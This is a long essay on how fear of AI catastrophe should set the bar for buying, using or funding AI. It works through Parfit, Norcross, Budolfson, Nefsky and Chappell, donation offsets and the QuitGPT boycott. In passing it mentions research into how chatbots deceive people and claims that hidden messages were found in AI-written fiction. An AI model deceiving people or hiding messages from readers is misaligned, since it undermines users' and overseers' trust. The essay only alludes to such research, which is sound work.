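Someone can escape this result by believing that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and says in a forum post, *High risk low reward*, that it is not well supported. If humanity only has to get through the invention of advanced AI and will be fairly safe afterwards, L is enormous whatever the risk is now. A person doesn't have to be confident of this for it to matter. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even if Thorstad's mathematics made reducing the risk a hundred times less valuable, it would still be worth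 far more than short-term projects. To cancel out the value of a vast future, someone would have to be almost sure that the risk will never fall close to zero. The arithmetic seems right, but a person who relies on it is letting a small probability of a huge future set their bar.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds a similar effect on people's incentives. The risk of extinction makes people more impatient, since they give less weight to a future that may not arrive, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner use this to explain why humanity spends too little on preventing catastrophes. This doesn't imply that people should spend less, but it suggests that those who judge the risk most serious may not be inclined to set themselves a higher bar.

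#### If AI goes well

Hopes for AI complicate the calculation further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary ageing and disease. He concludes that, counting only people who already exist, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, if people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of success is above 40/1,400, or about 3%. Bostrom's simplest model also allows a risk of up to about 97%, though he has warned against calling such a risk acceptable, because the model leaves out a great deal.

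Bostrom emphasised in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had set aside the question of how to make humanity's long-term survival most likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. One can reject Bostrom's conclusion and still learn from his argument about the bar. In the example, a person who dies in the catastrophe loses a possible 1,400 years instead of 40. Expecting that much from AI therefore makes it 35 times worse to add to the danger without bringing the benefits closer.

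They also make it valuable to bring the benefits sooner. About two people die every second. If a successful superintelligence would end all deaths, an act that made it arrive four seconds sooner would save about eight people, which is also the expected number of deaths from adding one in a billion to the risk of extinction. But the earlier arrival saves people only if AI goes well. To offset the added risk, the act would have to bring superintelligence eight seconds sooner at a p(doom) of 50%, and forty seconds sooner at 90%.

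Even on the fixed model, DanielW is right that people who think AI will probably end in disaster should expect less from its promised cures and long lives, so they have less benefit to weigh against the risk. This applies to benefits that depend on surviving, but not to the pleasure of reading a good story this year.

### When an act pushes both ways

Many acts that add to the danger of AI also reduce it. A researcher might pay for a chatbot to study how it deceives people. The fee helps the company build its next model, and the findings may help someone make that model safer.

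Suppose the fee adds one-billionth of the existing risk and the findings remove three-billionths. On the share model, with L at 8 billion lives, the researcher saves 1.6 lives on balance at a p(doom) of 10%, and 14.4 at 90%. If the two effects are swapped, the researcher loses 1.6 lives on balance at 10%, and 14.4 at 90%. A higher p(doom) therefore makes the net effect larger but doesn't change whether it is a benefit or a harm.

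In general, if an act adds a fraction a of the risk, removes a fraction b and has some other benefit B, its value is

B + (b − a) × p × L.

The log-odds model replaces p with p × (1 − p). In both models, fear changes the size of the last term, but the term's sign depends on whether b is greater than a. When the last term is large, B matters little, so people with a great deal to fear should care mostly about an act's net effect on the risk.

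DanielW wanted the most worried people to have the highest threshold for "any behavior increasing that risk". If he meant behaviour that increases the risk on balance, the formula supports him wherever p × L rises with fear. If he meant behaviour that increases it in any way, even while reducing it overall, his rule would stop the most frightened researchers from doing the work they have the strongest reason to do. The distinction may matter for the Unslop contest. As entertainment, the contest has only a benefit (B) and an added risk (a), so fear counts against it. If Gwern is right that it revealed hidden messages in AI fiction, it also reduces risk (b), and the organisers' high p(doom) raises both the value of that discovery and the expected harm from the publicity.

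People may exaggerate b. Someone who enjoys using AI can nearly always think of a way in which it helps with safety, and someone who joins an AI company to make it safer is making the same kind of bet with much more at stake. A sensible person will discount such estimates, but the discount should depend on how much people tend to overestimate their own usefulness, not on how likely the world is to end. Someone who judges the risk to be more serious also expects to lose more by wrongly refusing to do something that would have reduced it. That gives them more reason to find out whether an action would do more harm than good, but doesn't by itself justify assuming that it would.

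### The Proportionality Requirement

The argument so far treats the case against an act as a matter of expected harm. DanielW's opponent suspected him of using a different kind of moral reasoning, and many philosophers think that something other than consequences explains why people should do their part in a common effort. In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) argue that these philosophers also need to consider expected benefits. Their *Proportionality Requirement* is that, all else being equal, the strength of a person's reasons to contribute to a collective endeavour is proportional to the expected benefits of the contribution. They count avoiding harm as a benefit, so the requirement also covers reasons not to add to a danger.

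The philosopher Julia Nefsky describes a case in which three people meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One person has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and the third has only a quarter. The two bills together buy three bars. Adding the quarter would show goodwill and count as joining in, but it wouldn't buy any more food, and its owner has little or no reason to put it in. If that person had a dollar instead, adding it would buy a fourth bar, and they would have a strong reason to do so. If virtue, fairness or taking part mattered independently of any effect, it would be hard to see why 75 cents should make such a difference.

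Suppose a volunteer is choosing between two good causes: a candidate for governor who is far ahead and a candidate in a close local race. The governor's race is more important, but the local candidate needs the help, so the volunteer has more reason to join the local campaign. Under a theory based only on how important a cause is and how likely it is to succeed, the volunteer should join the campaign that is already winning.

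Nefsky's own theory comes closer. She holds that people can help to bring something about without making a difference to it, and she is sympathetic to the idea that their reasons to help are strongest when the outcome is most "up in the air", near 50-50. This resembles the peak in the log-odds model. Nye and colleagues test the idea with a worker who could help to unionise either of two shifts. The day shift needs three organisers, and exactly three others will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance. The night shift needs four, and the worker has a 50% chance of persuading three others to join. Each shift therefore has an even chance of success if the worker joins it. But on the day shift the worker would be either superfluous or not enough, while on the night shift they would be the necessary fourth if the others agree. The worker should obviously choose the night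 shift, but the theory can't explain this by how uncertain the outcomes are, because they are equally uncertain.

The example also shows why the log-odds model needs care. A given change in the log-odds has a larger effect on the probability when the chance of catastrophe is even, but an act may not change the log-odds at all. If someone who puts the risk at 50% does something that can't affect AI, like the worker on the day shift, e is zero and the act needs no benefit to justify it.

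Applied to DanielW's question, the requirement means that a person's reason not to promote AI should be proportional to Δp × L. A critic may call promoting AI reckless, unfair or disloyal to the cause. Nye and colleagues accept such language if the critic treats the act as more reckless or unfair when its expected harm is greater. A high p(doom) matters to the extent that it raises that harm, and in the previous models it sometimes doesn't. The requirement is just as awkward for abstainers. Nye and colleagues say people should spend less time on gestures and on arguing with hostile strangers online, and more on campaigns where their help could change the outcome. Someone terrified of AI who cancels a subscription and feels they have done their part may have overlooked a much stronger reason to lobby for regulation.

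The requirement can accommodate people who think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. They might give added risk three times the weight of removed risk. For the researcher whose fee adds one-billionth of the risk and whose findings remove three-billionths, the harm and the benefit would then be equal. The extra weight can change whether an act meets the requirement, but p(doom) still can't, because it multiplies both the harm and the benefit.

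Nefsky objects that proportionality asks too much, because it seems to condemn an occasional drive to the woods, or a single flight to Italy with a friend, by someone who otherwise produces very few emissions. Nye and colleagues answer that having the strongest moral reason not to do something doesn't make it wrong, since whether it is wrong also depends on whether others should blame the person for it. On that view, a worried person who uses a chatbot for fun may fail to meet the formula's bar without doing anything blameworthy.

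## How much difference one act makes

DanielW reached his figure of ten deaths for a hundred-millionth of AI development by dividing up a total, as friends split a restaurant bill. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people who divide up a total this way can end up letting others die.

### Two rescues

Parfit argued against the *share-of-the-total view*, on which each contributor is responsible for an equal fraction of the joint result. In his First Rescue Mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the miners' lift with their weight. Four people are ready to go. A fifth could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handedly. If the fifth person joins, each rescuer's share is 100/5, or 20 lives, which is more than ten. Someone who follows the share-of-the-total view will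 therefore join, and ten people will die needlessly, because the other four could have saved the miners without help.

In the Second Rescue Mission, only four people can reach the platform, and the lift that would save the hundred miners won't move without all four. One of them could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Each person's share of the miners' rescue is now 100/4, or 25 lives, so someone who counts shares will leave to save the fifty, and the hundred miners will drown.

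Parfit considered a repair. The fifth rescuer in the first mission cuts each of the other four shares from 25 lives to 20, so we might subtract those losses from the fifth rescuer's own share:

20 − 4 × 5 = 0.

In the second mission, the person who stays raises three other shares from nothing to 25, so we might add those gains:

25 + 3 × 25 = 100.

These answers are right, but they are no longer shares. Each of the four rescuers in the second mission now counts as saving all hundred miners, so their results add up to 400 lives. The repaired sum measures each person's *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happens if the person acts and what would have happened otherwise. This effect can be much smaller or much larger than an equal share.

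The same is true of harm. A person who contributes a hundred-millionth of a lethal AI system causes none of the deaths if AI companies would build the same system anyway, and all of them if it would never exist without that contribution. DanielW's figure of ten might still be a fair guess for someone who can't tell which case is closer to the truth, but that needs a separate argument.

### Small chances and small effects

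Someone who stops counting shares may decide that one person's act never matters, which Parfit thought was just as bad. His chapter lists five mistakes in "moral mathematics". The first is the share-of-the-total view, and the others are ignoring what sets of acts do together, ignoring small chances, ignoring very small effects, and ignoring effects too small to notice.

His example of a small chance is voting. He took an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested American state had about one chance in a hundred million of deciding a presidential election. At the time there were about 200 million Americans. If the better candidate's victory would bring them an average benefit b, and voting costs c, the expected value of a vote is

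(200,000,000 × b) / 100,000,000 − c = 2b − c.

The vote is worth casting if the average American would gain more than half as much from a better result as the voter loses by voting. The huge number of people affected roughly offsets the tiny chance that one vote changes the result.

Parfit also imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. Suppose there are 100 reactors, each with 1,000 parts that have that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. The probability of at least one catastrophe within ten days is about 63%. Chappell (2021) argues in *Parfit's Ethics* that a 0.002% chance of saving a million people is worth 20 lives on average. Anyone who wouldn't cause 20 deaths for some benefit therefore shouldn't take a 0.002% risk of a million deaths for it either.

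Small effects add up similarly. Parfit describes a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus and delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. Nobody minds two seconds, but the total delay is over half an hour. In another of his cases, a thousand torturers each used to turn a switch a thousand times on their own victim. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once for all thousand victims. No torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, but the victims suffer as much as before.

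Parfit concluded that pain can increase by an amount too small to notice. If none of the thousand steps made the pain any worse, the victims would be in no more pain at the end than at the start, but at the end they are in agony. Chappell adds that each press raises the pain of each of a thousand victims by, on average, a thousandth of the full amount, so one press causes as much suffering as fully torturing one person.

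Everyone would notice human extinction, so the dispute about imperceptible pain matters less for AI than the mistake of ignoring small chances. A person who says that one contest can't possibly change the future of AI may be treating a very small chance as zero.

### What people do together

Two men shoot and kill someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Looking at counterfactual effects leads to the awkward conclusion that neither gunman made the victim any worse off, because the other's bullet would have killed the victim anyway.

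In 1984 Parfit answered that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. To keep innocent people out of the set, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The victim would have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but it would have been enough for the gunmen to do so, so Astaire isn't one of the killers.

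A critic of the Unslop contest could use this principle to condemn its organisers for belonging to a group who together endanger everyone, even if the contest itself made no difference to the danger. But Parfit (1988) withdrew the principle in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, writing that "the mistake was mine". He had come to think that we never need to appeal to what groups do together, because the expected effects of single acts are enough.

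He began by distinguishing what would in fact be best from what a person ought to do on the evidence. If some miners are in one of two flooding shafts and nobody knows which, closing the right gate would save ten of them and closing the wrong one would save none. Closing a third gate would save nine wherever they are. A person ought to close the third gate, even though closing one of the other two would certainly save more.

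The gunmen are easy to condemn by this standard if neither knew about the other, because each had every reason to believe he was killing someone. They are also easy to condemn if they had agreed to shoot, because each made the other more likely to do so. But if they had no agreement and each was certain the other would fire, neither expected to make things worse. Parfit thought that how much we should blame them in that case depends on why they fired.

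He treated pollution similarly. When so many people pollute that one more makes no difference, a person who holds back can't make things worse, and will help if enough others hold back too. Even the slightest chance of that is a reason to hold back if doing so requires no sacrifice. Otherwise, the person has to weigh the sacrifice against the chance of helping.

Parfit's notes for a missing section give two more reasons for the change. First, we can't decide who belongs to a harmful group until we know whose acts have real effects. Second, dividing the harm into shares shows how strong a member's reason to leave is only when the *marginal effect*, the effect of one more act, equals the average effect. When they differ, he wrote, we should go by the marginal effect.

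Parfit also doubted that an act is worse because others are doing the same. A torturer's nephew visits on a holiday, when nobody is at work, but lightning has half primed the machines. If he presses the button, each victim's pain will rise exactly as much as on a working day. Parfit thought it made no moral difference whether the rest of the pain came from other torturers or from lightning.

He still saw a practical use for thinking about groups. A driver in Los Angeles who doesn't repair a faulty exhaust may feel no sympathy for the millions of people who each breathe slightly dirtier air. It may help to remember that such drivers together do great harm, or to imagine all the harm from one exhaust falling on one person. But these are ways of feeling the right amount of concern about the exhaust's effect, so they apply only if it has one.

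### Norcross's chickens

Shoppers rarely know how much difference one purchase makes. The philosophers Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan thought they had found a way for shoppers to decide without knowing this. Budolfson (2018) quotes all three at length and argues against them in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*.

Norcross supposes that 250 million Americans eat 25 chickens a year each. The industry won't respond if one of them stops, but it must respond at some point, since it would breed no chickens if everybody stopped. He guesses that it cuts production whenever another 10,000 people give up chicken, and that it then breeds 250,000 fewer birds a year. One person who gives up chicken therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds:

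1/10,000 × 250,000 = 25.

That is exactly the number of chickens the person would have eaten. Norcross admits he has no idea what the real figures are, and says they don't matter. Kagan explains why. If every T-th purchase makes the industry raise another T chickens, a shopper has a 1 in T chance of causing T chickens' worth of suffering, and T cancels out. The expected effect of buying a chicken is one more chicken raised, however rarely the industry responds.

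If this argument works for AI, there is a better way to justify DanielW's figure of ten deaths. It would be the average harm that someone who doesn't know the details should expect to cause, rather than one person's share of the catastrophe. That person would hardly ever make a difference, but the rare difference would be large enough to bring the average up to ten deaths.

### Budolfson's T-shirts

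Budolfson replies with the story of Richard, who prints paper T-shirts and sells them online. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. The shirts cost so little to make that he prints 20,000 at the start of every month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month.

This system has a threshold, like the chicken industry. The 18,001st buyer causes Richard to print 5,000 extra shirts. By Kagan's reasoning, buying one shirt should cause about one more to be printed on average, which would require a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the 18,001st buyer. But given Richard's sales figures, the chance is far lower.

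In general, when there is one threshold,

expected effect = P(the others stop exactly one short) × size of the jump.

Budolfson doesn't give a figure for the probability, but a rough estimate is easy. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with about 95% of months between 14,000 and 16,000. The first row of the table gives the result. The next two rows keep the same spread but move the centre closer to the threshold.

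| What the buyer knows about other sales | Chance of tipping the balance | Expected extra shirts |
|---|---|---|
| They centre on 15,000 | 1 in 80 billion | 0.00000006 |
| They centre on 17,000 | 1 in 9,300 | 0.54 |
| They centre on 18,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 4 |
| They are exactly 18,000 | Certain | 5,000 |

The expected effect of one purchase is close to zero in Richard's actual business, but would be well above one shirt if he usually sold about 18,000. A buyer who knew that exactly 18,000 people had bought shirts this month would be responsible for all 5,000 extra shirts. Kagan's figure of one shirt is right only for a buyer whose information about other buyers happens to make the chance of triggering the extra 5,000 equal to 1 in 5,000.

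The figure in the first row depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. If there is a 1% chance that the shirts suddenly become fashionable, and sales would then be equally likely to fall anywhere between 10,000 and 20,000, the expected effect rises to 0.005 shirts, which is still small but more than 80,000 times the figure in the table. Almost all of that effect comes from the possibility that the buyer is wrong about the market. Ord and colleagues gave the same warning about very small probabilities.

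Budolfson believes real supply chains are full of similar slack. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat for dog food. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford, and in hard times they may feed the animals less instead of keeping fewer. He concludes that the expected effect of buying meat is closer to zero than to the average effect. He doesn't infer that buying it is fine. He thinks people ought to do their part in many such cases, and that consequentialists can't explain why. This is uncomfortable for DanielW, who insisted that he was reasoning about consequences throughout.

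*Consequentialism and Collective Action*, by Hedden, defends the expected-effect argument for most real cases. Hedden points out that slack spaces thresholds further apart without removing them, so a purchase makes a difference less often but may make a bigger one. Budolfson's ranchers may raise the same number of cattle this year whatever one shopper does, but if their profits fall, some may switch to sheep or have less money for next year's herd. We know Richard's threshold only because Budolfson told us. Hedden says he doesn't know even roughly how many chickens the world eats, and he doubts that experts in the industry could locate its thresholds.

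Hedden also points out that a purchase can have much less effect than average and still be wrong. If a factory-farmed chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, then buying one chicken does more harm than good even if it causes only a fiftieth of a chicken to be raised. Likewise, someone who showed that an AI purchase does a thousandth of the average harm would still have to compare that harm with what the purchase is worth.

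### Nefsky's doubts and Chappell's replies

Julia Nefsky distrusts the appeal to expected value even when an act has a real chance of making a difference. *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* considers a car trip that pushes the atmosphere past a point where a new disaster begins. Because so many other people are burning fuel, the atmosphere would have passed that point an instant later anyway. The trip would matter only if emissions were about to peak just there and then fall, which is possible but very unlikely. Some philosophers answer that weather is chaotic, so even an instant's delay might prevent a storm. Nefsky replies that the delay might equally well cause one, so the two chances cancel out.

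Bringing a disaster forward by an instant does more harm when the disaster is extinction. If everybody dies one second sooner, eight billion people lose a second each, or about 250 years of life in total. But hastening a catastrophe does far less harm than causing one that would never have happened, so anyone estimating the harm of an act needs to know which of these it might do.

Nefsky's defence of the occasional drive to the woods, mentioned earlier, rests on a comparison with Ms Lavish, who takes her SUV along a scenic road most Sundays for fun. If one drive of each kind produces the same emissions and pleasure, we can't use expected value to condemn Lavish's without condemning the other. Nefsky therefore favours an *imperfect obligation*, which requires people to refrain often enough, but not necessarily every time.

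This suggests a milder form of DanielW's principle. If "enough" depends on how serious the danger is, those who fear AI most should hold back most often. A critic could not show that they had failed to do so from one contest alone, and would have to look at what they had done over several years.

Her doubt about tiny differences comes from a version of the torture case with a single victim. Each of a thousand torturers adds a fraction of a barely perceptible pain, and each gets a pleasant back massage for taking part. She argues that they all seem to act acceptably when judged by expected value.

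Chappell answered both doubts in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020). On the massages, he thinks a tiny pain lasting for decades may well outweigh the pleasure of a short massage. If instead each massage is worth more than the pain that goes with it, then the thousand massages together are worth more than all the pain. Anyone who still objects must think that many small pleasures can't make up for one person's agony, which is a serious view but has nothing to do with whether one torturer makes a difference.

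Chappell says that Budolfson's argument about tiny chances depends on other people being predictable. A shopper considering giving up meat for moral reasons should suspect that others are considering it too, so can't be sure that the threshold will stay far away. This reply works better for a growing movement than for a lone eccentric. Richard would need about 3,000 extra customers to pass his threshold. If fewer than 3,000 people might be persuaded to buy a shirt, a campaign won't change his printing any more than a single purchase will.

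In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell rejects the idea that a system can respond to large changes and yet never to small ones. Write V(k) for the value of the outcome when k people act. Then

V(N) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(N) − V(N − 1)].

If the left side isn't zero, at least one of the brackets isn't zero either, so at some point one more act makes a difference. This is a good answer to people who say that no single act ever could. But it doesn't show which bracket belongs to which person, and each of Richard's customers has excellent evidence that theirs is zero.

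#### Helping

Nefsky's own solution is to reject the assumption that an act can help only if it can make a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of people about to vote for Hillary Clinton. They feel they are making some small progress towards getting her elected, even though they don't imagine she will win by one vote. Nefsky thinks they are right. But she doesn't count every causal contribution as help, and in much of her work she tries to separate the useful contributions from the superfluous ones.

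In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) criticizes philosophers who leave usefulness out of their account of why a person should contribute. She discusses a crowd who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for thousands of thirsty men in a desert. Some philosophers say that a person should pour because doing so is taking part in a joint rescue. Nefsky asks why pouring would count as taking part if it didn't help. If it counts because it expresses solidarity, then a person could keep the water and hold up a sympathetic banner instead. Someone who calls a boycott of chatbots an act of solidarity faces the same question, since they could express solidarity and keep the subscription.

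Another proposal is that adding water to the cart is enough to make someone a participant, even if it doesn't change anyone's thirst. In its original form, this proposal gives people a reason to join groups that could exist but don't. Nefsky objects that people would then have a reason not to walk down a quiet street, because there would be a stampede if the whole city did so at once.

Her account of helping might explain why there is some reason not to promote AI even when doing so changes nothing, but it is less useful for setting a bar. To decide whether a good short story justifies helping a little towards catastrophe, we need to know how much an act helps. Nye and colleagues' example of the union organiser shows that this is hard to measure without going back to the chance that the act makes a difference.

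### When the average is a fair estimate

The chicken and T-shirt cases differ in how uncertain other people's purchases are relative to the distance between thresholds. On Norcross's figures, Americans eat 6.25 billion chickens a year and the industry responds to every 250,000. A 1% error in forecasting sales is 62.5 million birds, enough to cross 250 thresholds. Nobody can tell whether sales will stop just short of a threshold, so each position between two thresholds is about equally likely, and Kagan's cancellation works. Richard's sales vary by about a thousand shirts either way, and his next threshold is two thousand shirts beyond that range.

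Ignorance alone isn't enough, though. Hedden grants that someone might know neither Richard's sales nor his threshold and still know that he always prints plenty to spare. That person should expect sales to fall well short of the threshold, wherever it is. Hedden doubts that this happens in the chicken trade, where many producers act independently and none controls the total. A single firm that plans its capacity well ahead of demand could be more like Richard.

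Even when one more sale leads on average to one more unit of output, the extra unit may do more or less harm than a typical one. In Parfit's water-cart example, each pint helps the thirsty men equally until the cart is full, and any further pint runs down the drain. Someone who divided the total benefit by the number of pints would not learn that the next one was useless.

Anyone who uses DanielW's figure of ten deaths therefore has to know what happens to the money. A subscription goes to an AI company without passing through a wholesaler, but the company may already have fixed its plans for the year. If it does cut back when sales fall, a competitor may do the same work a month later. The effect also depends on what the company cuts. If it drops a shopping assistant and keeps its largest model, the lost sale prevents much less harm than the average suggests. If it drops its safety research,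 the cancellation may make the danger slightly worse.

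## Buying, using and investing in AI

DanielW did have a view about what happens to the money, and he used it to put a price on contributions to AI. He put total investment in AI at just under $2 trillion, so the hundred-millionth that he reckoned would cost ten lives comes to $20,000. One life therefore goes with every

$2,000,000,000,000 / (1/8 × 8,000,000,000) = $2,000.

He concluded that anyone who accepts these figures should think that contributing $2,000 to AI development is roughly as bad as killing a stranger. The higher someone's p(doom), the smaller the amount, as his principle requires. It is $25,000 for someone who puts the risk at 1% and $278 for someone who puts it at 90%.

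DanielW's opponent guesses that AI companies kept a few hundred dollars of what the Unslop contest spent, after paying to run their models. At DanielW's estimate of one death per $2,000, $300 amounts to 0.15 expected deaths. Few people would accept a 15% chance of killing someone to hold a fiction contest, so if his estimate is anywhere near right, he wins the argument about Unslop. A chatbot subscription at $20 a month looks nearly as bad. It brings in $240 a year, which amounts to 0.12 expected deaths if all of it goes into AI development.

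### Does $2,000 cost a life?

The estimate treats the next dollar as if it did exactly as much harm as the average dollar so far. Let k be the number of dollars of AI development that one dollar from a customer or investor finally brings about. Let q be the percentage by which the risk grows when AI development grows by 1%. Then

expected deaths per dollar = k × q / 2,000,

and DanielW's price assumes that k and q are both 1.

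His opponent objected that the risk isn't linear in money. But any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a sum as small as $300, so what matters is how fast risk rises with spending at today's level, which nobody has measured. Extra money might mostly make AI arrive sooner. Suppose a fatal system appears once companies have spent some fixed total, and they are spending $1 trillion a year. Then $2,000 brings the date forward by two-billionths of a year. Across a billion expected deaths, that adds up to two years of life lost, whereas at DanielW's price the same $2,000 would take someone's whole life. The loss would be greater if the earlier arrival also left less time for safety research.

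The $2 trillion is also questionable because it covers only money already invested. DanielW fears systems that nobody has built yet, so the total should include the money that will pay for them. If AI takes another $8 trillion to become dangerous, the price of a life rises to $10,000. DanielW called his figure conservative because a dollar now matters more than a dollar later. That is plausible for money that starts something, such as the first investment in a new laboratory, but less plausible for a subscription bought after the first $2 trillion.

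The sharpest disagreement was about k. The opponent said that when one person invests in an AI company, the company raises less from everyone else, so it ends up with slightly more money, on slightly better terms and with less effort. DanielW thought investment works the opposite way. His dollar would encourage "Steve" to invest a dollar, which would serve as collateral for borrowing two more. He said purchases have the same effect because they raise profits, which attract investors and persuade the company to expand.

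Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on who is paying and how. A company that can already raise all it wants has little use for one more investor. A famous backer of an obscure start-up may well bring in several Steves. But DanielW's version can't be true of every dollar, because Steve's dollar would then attract further investors of its own and the total would grow forever. If each dollar brings in f more, and each of those brings in f more, the total is

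1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f),

which is finite only if f is less than 1. An f of one half doubles the original dollar, and it takes an f of three quarters to turn one dollar into four.

The same calculation applies to DanielW's claim that adoption leads to more adoption. He expected that if the contest produced enjoyable stories, people would buy more AI fiction, publishers would come to depend on it, and AI would look even more appealing. But some of these later customers would have come anyway, and the contest would only have brought them in a little earlier.

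| Assumption | k | q | Expected deaths from $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanielW's price | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Each dollar finally becomes four | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Other people would have supplied 90% of the money | 0.1 | 1 | 0.015 |
| The same, and risk responds weakly to money | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0015 |

Even the last row gives about a 1 in 670 chance of killing someone, which is high for a short-story contest. Someone who shares DanielW's p(doom) can call the contest harmless only if k and q are much smaller than in that row, or if the contest did some good for safety.

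### Paying to cancel the harm

Late in 2025 a member of an online forum on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, asked a different question. Suppose someone wants to keep a chatbot subscription and make up for it with an *offset*, a donation that lowers the risk by as much as the subscription raises it. How large must the donation be? The forum member's model multiplies four quantities:

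donation per dollar = (company value per dollar of revenue) × (extra spending per dollar of value) × (cost of offsetting all AI companies' harm) / (all AI companies' spending).

The model sets the first input at $7, which is typical of start-ups, though investors had recently valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue. For the second, it assumes that companies raise and spend 5% to 20% of their value. It estimates total spending in 2026 at $66 billion, starting from the roughly $63 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised in 2025. The model assumes that these three do half the industry's spending and that the money lasts 18 months. Those assumptions actually give $84 billion, which would lower the answer by about a fifth. The cost of offsetting everything is the most speculative input. The forum member thought that AI safety groups spend $30 million to $100 million a year and that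 10 to 100 times as much might be enough, so the cost could be anywhere from $300 million to $10 billion.

With middling inputs, say 10% for the second quantity and $6 billion for the cost of the offset, the answer is

7 × 0.10 × 6/66 ≈ 0.06,

or six cents for each dollar of subscription. Six cents is also the model's median. Its mean is 87 cents, more than fourteen times as much, because in a few unlucky cases the offset is very expensive. At a multiple of 7, the stated ranges run from about a sixth of a cent to 21 cents. Even at Anthropic's multiple of 36, with everything else at its most expensive, the answer is only about $1.09. So the mean of 87 cents owes a great deal to the extreme tails.

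Using the mean cost overstates the donation needed here, although someone who cares about expected harm would normally use the mean. Suppose the cost of offsetting everything is equally likely to be $300 million or $10 billion, which averages $5.15 billion. Each donated dollar does over thirty times as much good if the true cost is $300 million as it does if the cost is $10 billion, and the expected value includes that larger benefit. Expected net harm therefore reaches zero with the donation that would be right if the cost were known to be about $580 million, roughly a ninth of the average.

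The probability of extinction, or p(doom), cancels out in this model, as it does for the researcher who pays for a chatbot to study it. Someone who puts p(doom) at 1% therefore owes the same offset as someone who puts it at 90%. A high p(doom) can still raise the bar indirectly, because someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone usually also thinks that making it safe is very hard, and would put the cost of the offset well above $10 billion.

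The forum member admitted having no idea of that cost, and said it was clearly false that money alone can make AI safe. The model also assumes that the donor's money does as much good as the average dollar spent on safety. Funding Anthropic might even be good if it is the least unsafe of the companies, though the forum member doubted this. In the end the forum member kept a Claude subscription and planned to donate an extra $240 a year to match its price, but was still undecided about whether offsetting makes sense.

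Jeffrey Ladish had already settled on the same ratio without a model. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (2023), he promised $240 to MIRI and $240 to GovAI, which works on AI regulation, to offset the $480 he expected to pay OpenAI over two years. He thought OpenAI was being reckless, but he found chatbots so useful for research that he thought it would be bad for the world if conscientious people worried about AI went without them. When asked why he chose one to one, he said he had no principled reason, but it was a natural number for people to settle on.

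Ladish considered the usual objection that someone with a fixed budget for doing good should spend all of it where it does the most good, and that using a chatbot doesn't change where that is. He thought this was a decent point, but replied that a public offset is a costly signal that can help people coordinate, much as vegetarianism does. His choice of charities is also open to question, because MIRI's staff had told him that the organisation was not heavily constrained by funding. One reader doubted that there was any harm to offset, suggesting that a steady income from customers might make OpenAI less dependent on venture capital and so less reckless.

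A LessWrong commenter claimed, without giving reasons, that donating less than $1 to a safety fund would offset a $20 payment to OpenAI. The estimates for a $240 subscription compare as follows.

| Source | What $240 of subscription calls for |
|---|---|
| DanielW's price | A benefit worth 0.12 of a life |
| Forum model, mean | A donation of $209 |
| Forum model, median | A donation of $14 |
| Ladish's ratio | A donation of $240 |
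| LessWrong commenter | A donation of less than $12 |

These figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. DanielW's price measures how much harm the money does, while the cost of an offset also depends on how much good a donation does, so a very harmful subscription can be cheap to offset if safety work is very effective. Ladish's ratio isn't an estimate of either. The forum model's two results come from the same inputs and differ only in the weight given to unlikely cases.

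Anyone who accepts both DanielW's price and the forum model has to believe that safety donations save lives remarkably cheaply. If a $240 subscription causes 0.12 of a death and a $14 donation offsets that harm, saving a life takes about $120 at the median price and about $1,740 at the mean. Cancelling the subscription and keeping the money would save 0.12 of a life, while donating another $240 would save about two lives at the median price. The person's worst failing would then be giving too little, whether or not they paid for a chatbot.

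### QuitGPT

These calculations so far cover only one customer. DanielW hoped that many customers acting together would have more effect. In 2026 many people tried to boycott ChatGPT, though few of the organisers' reasons concerned extinction.

The campaign, QuitGPT, began after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting Donald Trump. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, about 17,000 people had signed pledges early on. The campaign grew much faster at the end of February, when Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen its limits on military use and OpenAI agreed to take its place. In an interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers said "we are not an anti-AI movement" and demanded that OpenAI's executives stop funding Trump and the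 technology industry's political groups, and that the company refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

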